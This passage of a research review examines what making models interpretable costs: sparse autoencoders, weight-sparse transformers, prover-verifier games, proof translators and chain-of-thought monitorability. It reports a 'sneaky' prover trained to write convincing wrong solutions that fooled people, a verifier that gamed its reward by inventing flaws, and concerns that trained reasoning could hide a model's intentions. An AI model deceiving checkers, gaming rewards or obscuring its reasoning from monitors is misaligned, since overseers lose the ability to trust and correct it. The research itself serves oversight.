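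## Is it cheaper to let the model find the concepts and name them afterwards?

Guide Labs fixed a list of about 33,000 named concepts for Steerling-8B, and the model still needed three times as many unnamed ones. The alternative is to train a network without a list of concepts, find the features it has learned, and then try to name them. The resulting vocabulary should fit the model better, since it describes properties the model already represents. But people have to work with whatever features the network learned, including those they can't name.

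### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a representation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a version with two steps:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the model's representation at one layer. The weights W_enc turn it into one score per feature, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each feature also has a direction, stored in W_dec. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its feature's score and adds the results to b, a learned constant. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖², the squared difference between the representation and its reconstruction.

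Training uses no human labels and produces a dictionary of numbered features. The limit on active features builds on the superposition hypothesis and also assumes that a network uses only a few of its many concepts at a time. To name a feature, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and guesses what they have in common.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features. As Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out, an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every representation perfectly with a single active feature but would reveal nothing about the model's structure.

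An autoencoder that runs beside a model is a post-hoc explanation, so it doesn't reduce the model's capability. The model loses capability only when its answer has to go through the autoencoder's features.

### Choosing a few features for a task

*AnyBottle*, published in October 2026, describes a way to build a concept bottleneck model from such a dictionary. The backbone and the dictionary stay fixed while the method chooses concepts:

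1. An opaque classifier, the teacher, learns the task from the backbone's representation.
2. The method fits a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far to the teacher's outputs, and finds the images where the fit is worst.
3. In those images, it finds regions that the teacher relies on and the current concept model does not. Features that are active there become candidates.
4. It adds the candidate with the highest score ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖, where c_j lists feature j's activation on every image and R is the part of the teacher's outputs that the chosen concepts don't yet explain. It then retrains the concept model and begins another round.
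5. When further rounds stop helping, it trains a final predictor on the correct labels.

On a set of ten everyday classes, for instance, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws. Naming comes last, when an automated agent can edit or generate images to test whether a feature responds to, say, colour or shape. This takes too many resources for a dictionary of 8,192 features but is feasible for a few dozen.

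| Dataset | Concepts chosen | Accuracy compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 everyday classes) | 34 | +0.3 points |
| Dogs-10 (breeds) | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 447 | −2.2 |

The concept model roughly matches its teacher on four datasets and trails by about two points on the others. But both use the same frozen backbone, so these figures measure only the accuracy lost in the final step, from representation to answer. They don't show how either model compares with a network whose layers are all trained on the task. The teacher for skin lesions was also weak, so it was easy to come close to.

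Matching the teacher isn't good evidence that the method found the right concepts. When the team chose features at random, the models still beat the teacher slightly on Imagenette, Machines-15 and Flowers-102, although they needed more features. On skin lesions, random selection lowered performance by 11.7 points. For the easier tasks, the necessary information seems to be spread so widely across the dictionary that many different selections of features work.

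Schrodi and colleagues compare discovered and imposed concepts more directly, because both of their models use the same backbones. They discovered concepts with a different technique, matrix factorization, which also rewrites representations as combinations of learned directions.

| Task | Opaque model | Imposed concepts (label-free) | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.9% | 78.1% | 79.0% |
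| CUB | 76.7% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Places365 | 53.7% | 50.7% | 50.9% |

Discovery is cheaper, but by less than a point. The saving might be larger against imposed concepts that didn't leak.

### Running a language model on the reconstruction

To measure how much capability language models lose, researchers replace the representation at one layer with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and see how much worse the predictions become. In 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues did this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, using a dictionary of 16 million features. Replacing the representation at a single layer raised the loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

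The same autoencoder preserved 98.2% of performance by an older measure, which compares the damage from using its reconstruction with the damage from setting the whole representation to zero. Since zeroing the representation ruins the model, even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

In the newest figures, which come from smaller models, Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the loss rose by 0.08 to 0.24 across nine models. This lowers the geometric mean probability given to the correct token by about 8 to 21%. For a model whose loss is 2.5, the increase is equivalent to a difference of 1.7 to 4.6 times in compute, according to the power law that Madsen and colleagues fitted to ordinary next-token models. This conversion is rough because the power law comes from other models.

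These dictionaries were small, with only four features for each number in the representation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google report in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) that larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduce the damage. But Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, so the low figures for small models may not hold for large ones.

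Delisle and Tan also show why another common measure, the share of variance explained, can make a reconstruction look much better than it is. In many language models, a few extremely large values make most of the variation lie along one direction. An autoencoder reproduces that direction almost perfectly, which hides errors everywhere else:

total error ≈ (1 − w) × error outside the main direction

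Here w is the main direction's share of the variance, and both errors are fractions of variance left unexplained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Across the models tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. Adding a small bypass to carry the main direction around the autoencoder reduced the damage to predictions by up to 44%.

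### Making the connections readable

A dictionary of features for one layer doesn't show how the model computes them. The weight-sparse transformers that OpenAI published in November 2025 address this by having few enough connections to trace. After each training step, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

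They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of connected parts) that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer has one neuron that is active on any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections, and its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network.

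A second circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible name for the circuit, because the researchers used their explanation to predict a failure nobody had yet seen.

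This readability greatly reduces capability. With the total number of weights held constant, setting more of them to zero raises the loss. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both loss and readability, but the team had trouble preserving readability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These networks also need 100 to 1,000 times more compute, partly because of hardware. An H100, a common AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on other work, including calculations with scattered weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues expect improvements but think such models are unlikely ever to match the capability of leading ones.

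They therefore also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This worked less well on a second task. If the approach scaled, the ordinary model would keep its capability, but the sparse model would be an after-the-fact explanation of the ordinary model.

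Even the sparse models aren't fully readable. Some concepts are still spread over several neurons that also have other functions, and the meaning of some signals depends on their strength as well as on whether they are on. Researchers may make further progress by studying single connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one by one, which isn't true of ordinary models.

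### Do the features get accurate names?

Some discovered features clearly respond to what their names suggest. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the score for their saw-blade feature fell significantly. It is harder to establish how often this holds across a dictionary. McDougall and colleagues test names by having a language model describe a feature from examples, then checking whether the description is enough to tell which new passages activate it. They found that features that activate less often tend to be easier to describe. They also note that there is no consensus on how to measure a feature's quality, so there is no agreed figure for the share with accurate names.

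*AnyBottle* reports how well descriptions matched the chosen features in its text experiments. One language model described each feature, a second used the description to predict the feature's activation on new documents, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activation. The average score was 0.47 for news topics and 0.53 for sentences from medical abstracts. A correlation of about 0.5 means that a description accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in its feature. Yet these concept models were within 0.2 points of their teachers' accuracy. The names that the automated agent produced for images have not yet been checked systematically.

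A description can also pass a weak test because it is too broad. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scores well on a test that mostly rewards coverage, because it covers every such case, but it also covers many sentences where the feature is inactive. They tried a stricter test that describes features as patterns of words. For one feature in GPT-2, an early language model, the pattern was right 97% of the time and matched 56% of activations. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%. Word patterns can't express every idea, so a better description of the second feature may exist. But they also reported that many GPT-4 features were active in unrelated contexts, so no single name would fit them. Other features may be coherent but match no human concept, as may happen in chess programs that play better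 than any person.

An accurate name is also less useful if the feature is an artifact of how the dictionary was trained. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same GPT-2 data with different random starts. Of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions, an average of 47 had no close match in another run. Removing the dominant direction mostly fixed this for the top features, but across whole dictionaries only 44 to 68% of features recurred.

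Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar problem in transcoders, which use sparse features to imitate what a layer computes. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 reappeared in a second run, and 7,600 of those closely matched single neurons in the original model. Many of the other features were easy to interpret. For about three quarters of the two-word phrases tested, the dictionary had a feature that was most active on exactly that phrase, while almost no phrase had such a neuron. But the features that didn't match neurons reflected the layer's computation poorly, so a feature can have a clear, accurate name without being something the model uses.

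### What a vocabulary without reliable names can do

Discovered features have an advantage over an imposed list because they can expose a model's shortcuts. If a bird classifier relies on reeds in the background, a list of plumage and beak shapes has no entry for them, so the information can only leak through other scores. A dictionary of discovered features may contain one for reeds, and a person who recognises it has found the shortcut. *AnyBottle* makes this easier by reducing thousands of features to a few dozen on some tasks. It will also reproduce any shortcut its teacher uses, so someone still has to examine the features, and there are 447 of them for skin lesions, where a doctor's check would be especially valuable.

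But the model's reasons were supposed to be ones that a person can read and correct. A doctor can disagree with a high score for "irregular border", but not with a high score for feature 1,985. If that feature is given the wrong name, the doctor's correction changes something other than what the doctor intended. The model's accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the features are named after training and shuffling all the names would leave every prediction the same. The small gaps for discovered concepts therefore measure the accuracy lost by using a short list of features, whether or not people can understand them.

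Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tried to measure how much performance GPT-2 loses when it can use only what the descriptions of its features capture. They described each feature with word patterns because checking descriptions in ordinary English was too expensive at the time. They then replaced each feature's activation with the value its description predicted, rebuilt the representation from those values, and ran the rest of the model on the result. The model performed better than a version that explained only pairs of adjacent words, which is a weak baseline. Richer descriptions might do much better.

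## What does it cost to make a solver's answers checkable?

Concept layers and feature dictionaries both require people to interpret the numbers inside a model. Designers can avoid this by requiring only that the solver's written solution be checkable. Training then has two goals, making answers correct and making them easy to check, and improving one can worsen the other.

### The prover-verifier game

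Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI set this up as a game between two language models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to mathematics problems. A much smaller one, the verifier, reads each problem and solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The prompt tells the prover which of two roles to play, helpful or sneaky. Training rewards the prover for solutions that get a high score, but they must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The verifier stands in for a person, who may also be less capable than the system under review.

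The team calls a prover checkable if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same model family.

Without soundness, acceptance would mean little, because a verifier could accept every correct solution just by accepting everything. No neural network meets either condition perfectly, so the team looked for a helpful prover that is usually right and usually accepted, and a verifier that resists a limited set of attacks. People are imperfect verifiers too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may misjudge even a prescribed check.

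Training runs in rounds, and each round starts with fresh copies of both models. The verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earned a reward. It writes a batch of solutions to each problem in its assigned role, and each solution earns:

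reward = r × c × V′ if V′ > 0, and −1 otherwise

Here V′ is the verifier's score minus the average score for the batch. The role r is +1 for helpful and −1 for sneaky, and c is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The helpful prover gains most from a correct solution that is more convincing than its other solutions, and loses from a convincing wrong one. The sneaky prover gains from a convincing wrong solution and loses from a convincing correct one. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Those wrong solutions then go into the verifier's next training set, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

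One danger is that the verifier learns to recognise the two roles by their style without checking the mathematics. Late in the first round, a very small classifier could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly, but by the last round it did little better than guessing. Under an alternative reward that put correctness ahead of convincingness, the two styles stayed distinct and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

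### What Kirchner and colleagues found

The experiment used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math word problems. For comparison, the team also trained a prover only to get the final answer right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts that prover's accuracy at about 80% and the accuracy after checkability training at about 60%. The legibility tax is therefore about 20 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers doubles. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that checkability training improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness did, which would put the starting model's accuracy at about 40%.

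Training for correctness alone made the solutions longer, because the prover began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Seventy-five contractors made 15,983 judgements of whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. They judged solutions from the helpful prover, which was trained for checkability, about as accurately as the starting model's.

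The time limit probably makes the difference look larger than it would be for readers with more time, since a long solution is hard to judge in 45 seconds even if every step is clear. The choice of problems may also exaggerate the difference, because the study left out problems that a prover always solved or always failed. For a more accurate prover, the remaining problems are likely to be harder, and people may find their solutions harder to judge however they are written.

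The 20-point tax may also be too high. A single network played both roles, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because learning to write wrong solutions interfered with writing correct ones. The helpful prover was also still improving from round to round. And the team could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when solutions were less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. The 20-point figure compares two particular models, and other training choices could give a different tax.

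Checkability training also produces a model that is good at deceiving readers. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from a late round multiplies 3 by 5 to get 15 for Shawna, then 15 by 5 to get 75 for the father, in the same tidy format as a correct solution. In a pilot study, ten contractors became worse at judging sneaky solutions as the rounds went on. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result. If the result holds, people were becoming easier to fool over the same rounds in which the verifier improved.

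### How weak should the verifier be?

The results above come from a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training went much the same way with verifiers up to about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, though larger verifiers in that range were harder to fool. With a verifier at a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of the team's attacks succeeded after the first round of training, while the verifier at a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth round.

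When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable. Asked for the age of Shawna's father, the prover wrote a long passage about defining useful notation and concluded that he paid 385 dollars. A verifier this weak may not be able to check even a good solution, so its scores are a poor training signal for the prover.

When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. A strong verifier may also put less pressure on the prover to write simply. They accept that better training settings might have made both extremes work. Their evidence on how people judged solutions in the equal-size case comes from the flawed pilot.

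The useful range may also move as solvers improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that a solver's capability mainly affects how easily a verifier can detect its errors, so a verifier that works with one solver may be too weak for a more capable one.

### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that two models could reduce the tax. One could reason in whatever way gives the best answers, and the other could turn the result into a solution that people can check. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They trained a solver for correctness alone and froze it, then trained a translator that reads the problem and the solver's solution and writes a new solution with the same final answer.

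The translator plays a version of the same game. In its faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness, which originally required the prover to get every problem right. Their definition only requires the verifier to accept correct solutions, so a prover can be checkable without always being right.

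The solver and the translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open model with seven billion weights. The verifier started from a model with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems in grade-school mathematics, the accuracies were:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

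The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee conclude that their method avoids the legibility tax.

### Has the tax disappeared?

The tiny loss of accuracy follows almost directly from the design, because a translator that copies the solver's last line keeps the solver's accuracy, whatever it writes above that line. The rest of the text needs to help a weaker reader tell right answers from wrong ones, and the four accuracies don't measure whether it does. Kim and Lee ran no human study. They report that the translations became shorter and better structured over the rounds, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. With a smaller verifier, of half a billion weights, they saw little improvement in legibility.

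One of their samples shows why shorter text isn't necessarily easier to check. The problem is to find the total number of books borrowed from a library if people borrowed 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator gives yesterday's number as 42, calculates 3 × 42 = 126 for today, and gives the answer as 168. It leaves out the addition, which was in the solver's own solution. The sneaky translator from the same round writes almost the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. To tell which answer is right, readers have to notice the missing step and do the sum themselves, which is easy here but might not be in a longer problem.

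The solver was also wrong on 43% of the test problems. Since the faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer, it must write up the wrong answers too, and the system depends on the verifier to reject them. A better measure of the tax would be the share of all problems for which the system gives a correct answer and the verifier accepts it. If the verifier accepted 45 of the 57 correct answers per 100 problems, someone who acted only on accepted answers would lose 12 percentage points, even though the solver's accuracy hadn't changed. They would also need to know how many wrong answers the verifier accepted.

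The jointly trained model is a weak comparison as well. It kept about a quarter of the accuracy that training for correctness added, while the model that Kirchner and colleagues trained kept about half. Kim and Lee used different models and a different learning algorithm from Kirchner and colleagues, and they stopped the joint training after four rounds, compared with eight for the translator. More importantly, the joint model had to work out the answer in the text that the verifier read, while the translator started from a finished solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the lack of reasoning before the proof may be another main cause of the joint model's loss. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before a separate answer, so a jointly trained reasoning model might lose much less than 35 points.

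The system also replaces some of the accuracy loss with extra compute. The solver and the translator are the same size, and each can write up to 2,048 tokens. If the translation is as long as the original solution, each answer takes roughly twice the compute, which is a 100% tax by Leike's preferred measure.

Kim and Lee show that a separate translator can preserve accuracy, but not that its output is as checkable as the prover's in the original experiment. Making answers that checkable may still reduce accuracy.

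### Checkable answers and readable reasoning

Even a perfect translation would not show how the solver arrived at 168, only that 168 is right. The solver produces its answer before the translator starts, so the translation has no influence on it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure these two properties separately in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They test whether a model uses its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at successive points and recording how much the probability of the final answer changes. If it hardly changes, the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote the reasoning. They test whether the reasoning is checkable by deleting the answer from it and giving the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model reaches the same answer both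 times.

Researchers trained a small model, with three billion weights, on 40 puzzle-like tasks and rewarded only correct answers. The model's use of its reasoning declined on 19 tasks, and the sufficiency of that reasoning declined on 17. On a task that required a series of changes to a grid of numbers, for instance, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so the written reasoning contributed little.

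The team then added a reward for sufficient reasoning. Sufficiency rose, the model's answers came to depend more on the reasoning it wrote, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer-only reward. On these tasks, making the reasoning more checkable appears to have caused almost no loss of accuracy. But the standard for checkability was much lower than in the prover-verifier game. The checking model was stronger than the solver, no sneaky prover tried to fool the checker, and reasoning can count as sufficient even with steps missing.

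Accurate models don't necessarily write reasoning that weaker ones can use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models. They gave weaker models the beginning of each chain and tested whether they could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked tenth on how well weaker models did with its reasoning, while Kimi-K2, the third most accurate, ranked first. The correlation between accuracy and this measure was −0.35, which could easily be due to chance with only 12 models.

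A checkable answer won't reveal shortcuts, such as the bird classifier's reliance on scenery, or aims the solver doesn't state. The solver's original reasoning might reveal them, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that training the chain of thought itself to look good could teach a model to hide its intentions. This is partly why they favour a separate translator.

### When checking improves accuracy

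Training for checkable solutions can also raise accuracy. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes a model that learned from its own solutions to grade-school problems. One version trained on every solution with the right final answer. Another trained only on those that also passed checks on their arithmetic, their logical flow and the constraints in the problem, which removed about a third of the solutions with right answers. After five rounds, the version with the extra checks got 51.2% right on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, compared with 46.2% for the other version and 45.5% for the starting model.

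A likely explanation is that a solution can reach the right number through faulty steps, and a model that learns from it learns those steps too. These mistakes may do little harm on the training problems but more on unfamiliar ones. The checks in this experiment removed bad examples but didn't require the model to write for a much weaker reader. Kirchner and colleagues found a loss of capability when they added that requirement.

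The two goals are also closer together when the task is to prove a theorem, because the argument is itself the answer and a gap leaves it incomplete, whereas a word problem can be graded on its final number alone. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. They based its reward on the score from a verifier, which gave 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The model also had to assess its own proof, and it received more reward for admitting an error than for claiming that a flawed proof was correct.

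The verifier also needed checking, because its training at first rewarded it only for predicting experts' scores. It could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the flaws it reported. The team added a second check on whether the reported flaws were real, which raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. A model trained to write proofs that survive checking can therefore still perform well. But Shao and colleagues don't compare it with an otherwise identical model trained without the verifier, so we can't tell whether that training raised or lowered capability. The verifier was also as large as the prover, and that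 arrangement gave poor legibility in the grade-school experiment. Mathematical experts graded the competition proofs, so we know that specialists could follow them, but not whether a weaker reader could.

The system also used a lot of compute. For the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs and 64 verifier reports on each, a total of 4,096 reports before it revised anything.

### Checking research mathematics

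Grade-school solutions take seconds to check, but advanced ones can take hours. For *Hard2Verify* (2026), people marked each step as right or wrong in 200 solutions by leading models to difficult competition problems. The project took more than 500 hours of labour, or at least two and a half hours per solution on average. That is about 200 times the 45 seconds that the OpenAI contractors had.

Research problems are harder still. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty experts refereed the 39 resulting solutions, two or three to each. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The referees repeatedly found that solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones.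 Some solutions attributed a crucial claim to "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain the result. Such a proof can look thorough but give the reader the least help with the steps most likely to contain an error.

For the third batch of problems, whose results came out in October 2026, referees scored correctness and exposition separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists nine correct solutions out of ten for ProofCouncil, the best of the five systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on only four, so at least five of its correct solutions got less than full marks for how they were written. This shows that a system can get research mathematics right without writing it up well. The marks don't measure a legibility tax, because nobody tested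 a version of ProofCouncil trained to write more clearly.

Several teams now translate such proofs to make them easier to verify. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) use a language model to divide a proof into short modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them in ordinary language, and a model then checks the modules one at a time. In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this result as if it showed that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The verifier caught the mistake once both statements appeared in the same module.

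This approach can check translations more strictly than Kim and Lee's, which required only the final answers to match. The translating model can compare its version with the whole original proof and repair any differences. The solver loses no accuracy, because the translation happens afterwards. But translating takes extra computation, and it may fix or introduce an error without anyone noticing.

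In *Theoria* (2026), the translator must state every premise before using it and can reject a solution if it finds a false fact or an unjustified leap. The system then attempts a repair or declines to answer. This avoids tidy justifications for wrong answers, but some correct answers may never reach the user because the system couldn't justify them.

Translation helps verifiers, but they still miss many errors. On 16 solutions from the second batch of First Proof problems, a single run of Barkallah and colleagues' method found 66% of the errors that referees had identified, compared with 54% when the same model read the original proofs. There were 24 errors in total, so the difference is about three errors. In 100 research papers with errors that their authors later corrected, the method missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

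## What does it cost to keep a model's reasoning in readable language?

A solution that people can check may not show how the model reached it. To learn that, people have to read the model's reasoning, which current reasoning models mostly write out as a chain of thought. Keeping that text readable could limit the model in two ways. The model might reach better answers if its text could depart from ordinary language, or it might reach answers faster with less text or none.

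### Why long reasoning has to pass through words

A language model produces one token at a time, running through its layers in order for each one. It picks the next token using scores computed from the last layer's representation. Later positions can use the representations of earlier ones, but each layer can use only what the layers below it produced. A result in the last layer can therefore reach the first layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that long serial chains of reasoning must pass through the written text.

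Suppose a problem takes 200 steps, each depending on the one before, and the model has 50 layers and needs one layer per step. The model has to go through its layers four times, so it must write at least three tokens along the way.

Those tokens come from a fixed list, so a chain of thought also imposes a human vocabulary on a computation. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. In Steerling-8B, the representation behind each choice has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. Much of that is probably useless to the next step, but the model can send it back to the first layer only through the token. Unlike a list of bird attributes, though, words can be combined without limit. A model that can't express something in one token can use twenty, so the restriction should mainly add time and compute.

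The constraint is also loose, because the model can do some of its reasoning in the 50 layers of computation between any two tokens, which nobody can read. The model in the example might need only three tokens for the 200 steps, but a person would need far more to follow them. Models usually write much more than the minimum, probably because they learned from people who explain themselves, but training could change that.

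### Why training on answers changes the text

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without worked examples of reasoning to imitate. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. R1-Zero became steadily better at solving problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

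Neither part of the reward depends on whether a person can follow the text. If a chain of thought switches from English to Chinese halfway through and ends in the right answer, training makes the switch more likely along with everything else in the chain, whether or not the switch helped.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists further ways that reinforcement learning could make reasoning less informative. Length limits encourage a model to write down less of its reasoning. Training may also steer the model away from lines of reasoning that tend to end in low rewards, even if nobody penalises the text directly, and random training noise can shift the text too. Training on answers does not always cause drift, however. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce how much a monitor could learn from the reasoning, and even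 increased it early in training.

### DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language

For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test of this reward on a model with seven billion weights. Without it, the model's text mixed languages more and more as training went on, even though the model had started from the same readable examples as R1. The reward kept the language stable, while performance was about the same on a mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on a coding one.

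This loss is small, much smaller than the 20 points that Kirchner and colleagues' prover lost, but DeepSeek also required much less of its model. A chain of thought can be entirely in English and still skip steps, use private abbreviations or repeat itself for pages. The test therefore measures only how much staying in one language lowers performance, for one fairly small model.

A stricter standard would be whether a reader can use the reasoning. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, divide this into legibility, whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, whether the text contains everything a person would need to produce the same output. They had a capable language model rate both, and the reasoning that several leading models produced on hard benchmarks scored highly.

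But the leading open models did relatively poorly when Roytburg and colleagues gave the beginnings of their reasoning chains to weaker models to continue. The ranking stayed much the same when the team changed the weak model or moved between mathematics, science and law-school admission questions, and chain length didn't explain it. The two findings are compatible because a strong rater may follow a compressed argument that a weak model can't continue. Neither study measures a capability cost, which would require training the same model with and without pressure to write for weaker readers.

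### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning removes the need to write. One form is continuous thought. An ordinary model turns its last representation hₜ into a token and takes the entry for that token as its next input. In Coconut, a method that the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes, the model skips the token:

next input = hₜ

Each reasoning step is no longer limited to 17 bits. When the model is finding a route through a network of towns, for example, hₜ can hold a weighted mixture of several towns it has not yet ruled out, whereas a written step names only one. According to the survey, researchers have shown that models can carry several lines of reasoning at once in this way.

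The survey also describes a proof that a latent state with high certainty allows precise execution but inhibits exploration. Continuous thought should therefore help most when a problem requires search. It may do worse on long exact calculations, because a list of numbers that stands for roughly 7 can pass its error on to the next step, while a written "7" stays exact.

The other form is a looped model, which sends its representation through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Running a block of 20 layers three times gives 60 layers of computation with the weights of 20. Kahn (2026) reports in a *Fortune* article about OpenAI's Astra model that looped models in some studies matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which would mean that a standard model needs two to ten times as much.

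A looped model can still write a chain of thought, so that range does not measure the cost of readable reasoning. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that looping only adds computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do. A model that loops more may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger model. The savings from looping would count toward the cost of readability only if designers had to give up loops to keep the text informative.

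*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) suggests that loops and written reasoning help in different ways. Its coding models did best with a single extra loop. That loop alone improved results on reasoning tasks by less than ten points, but combining it with written reasoning improved them by more than the sum of the two separate gains. The paper's explanation is that writing divides a problem into steps, while the loop improves the representation behind each step.

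### Latent and written reasoning compared

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) makes one of the more direct comparisons. On mathematics problems, earlier latent methods fell further behind written reasoning as the models grew. The paper's own method, LOTUS, gives a looped model a set of blank positions and trains it to recover the tokens of a correct written solution from all of them at once. With three billion weights, it matched the accuracy of written reasoning:

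| Form of the written reasoning | Accuracy of LOTUS | Reduction in thinking time |
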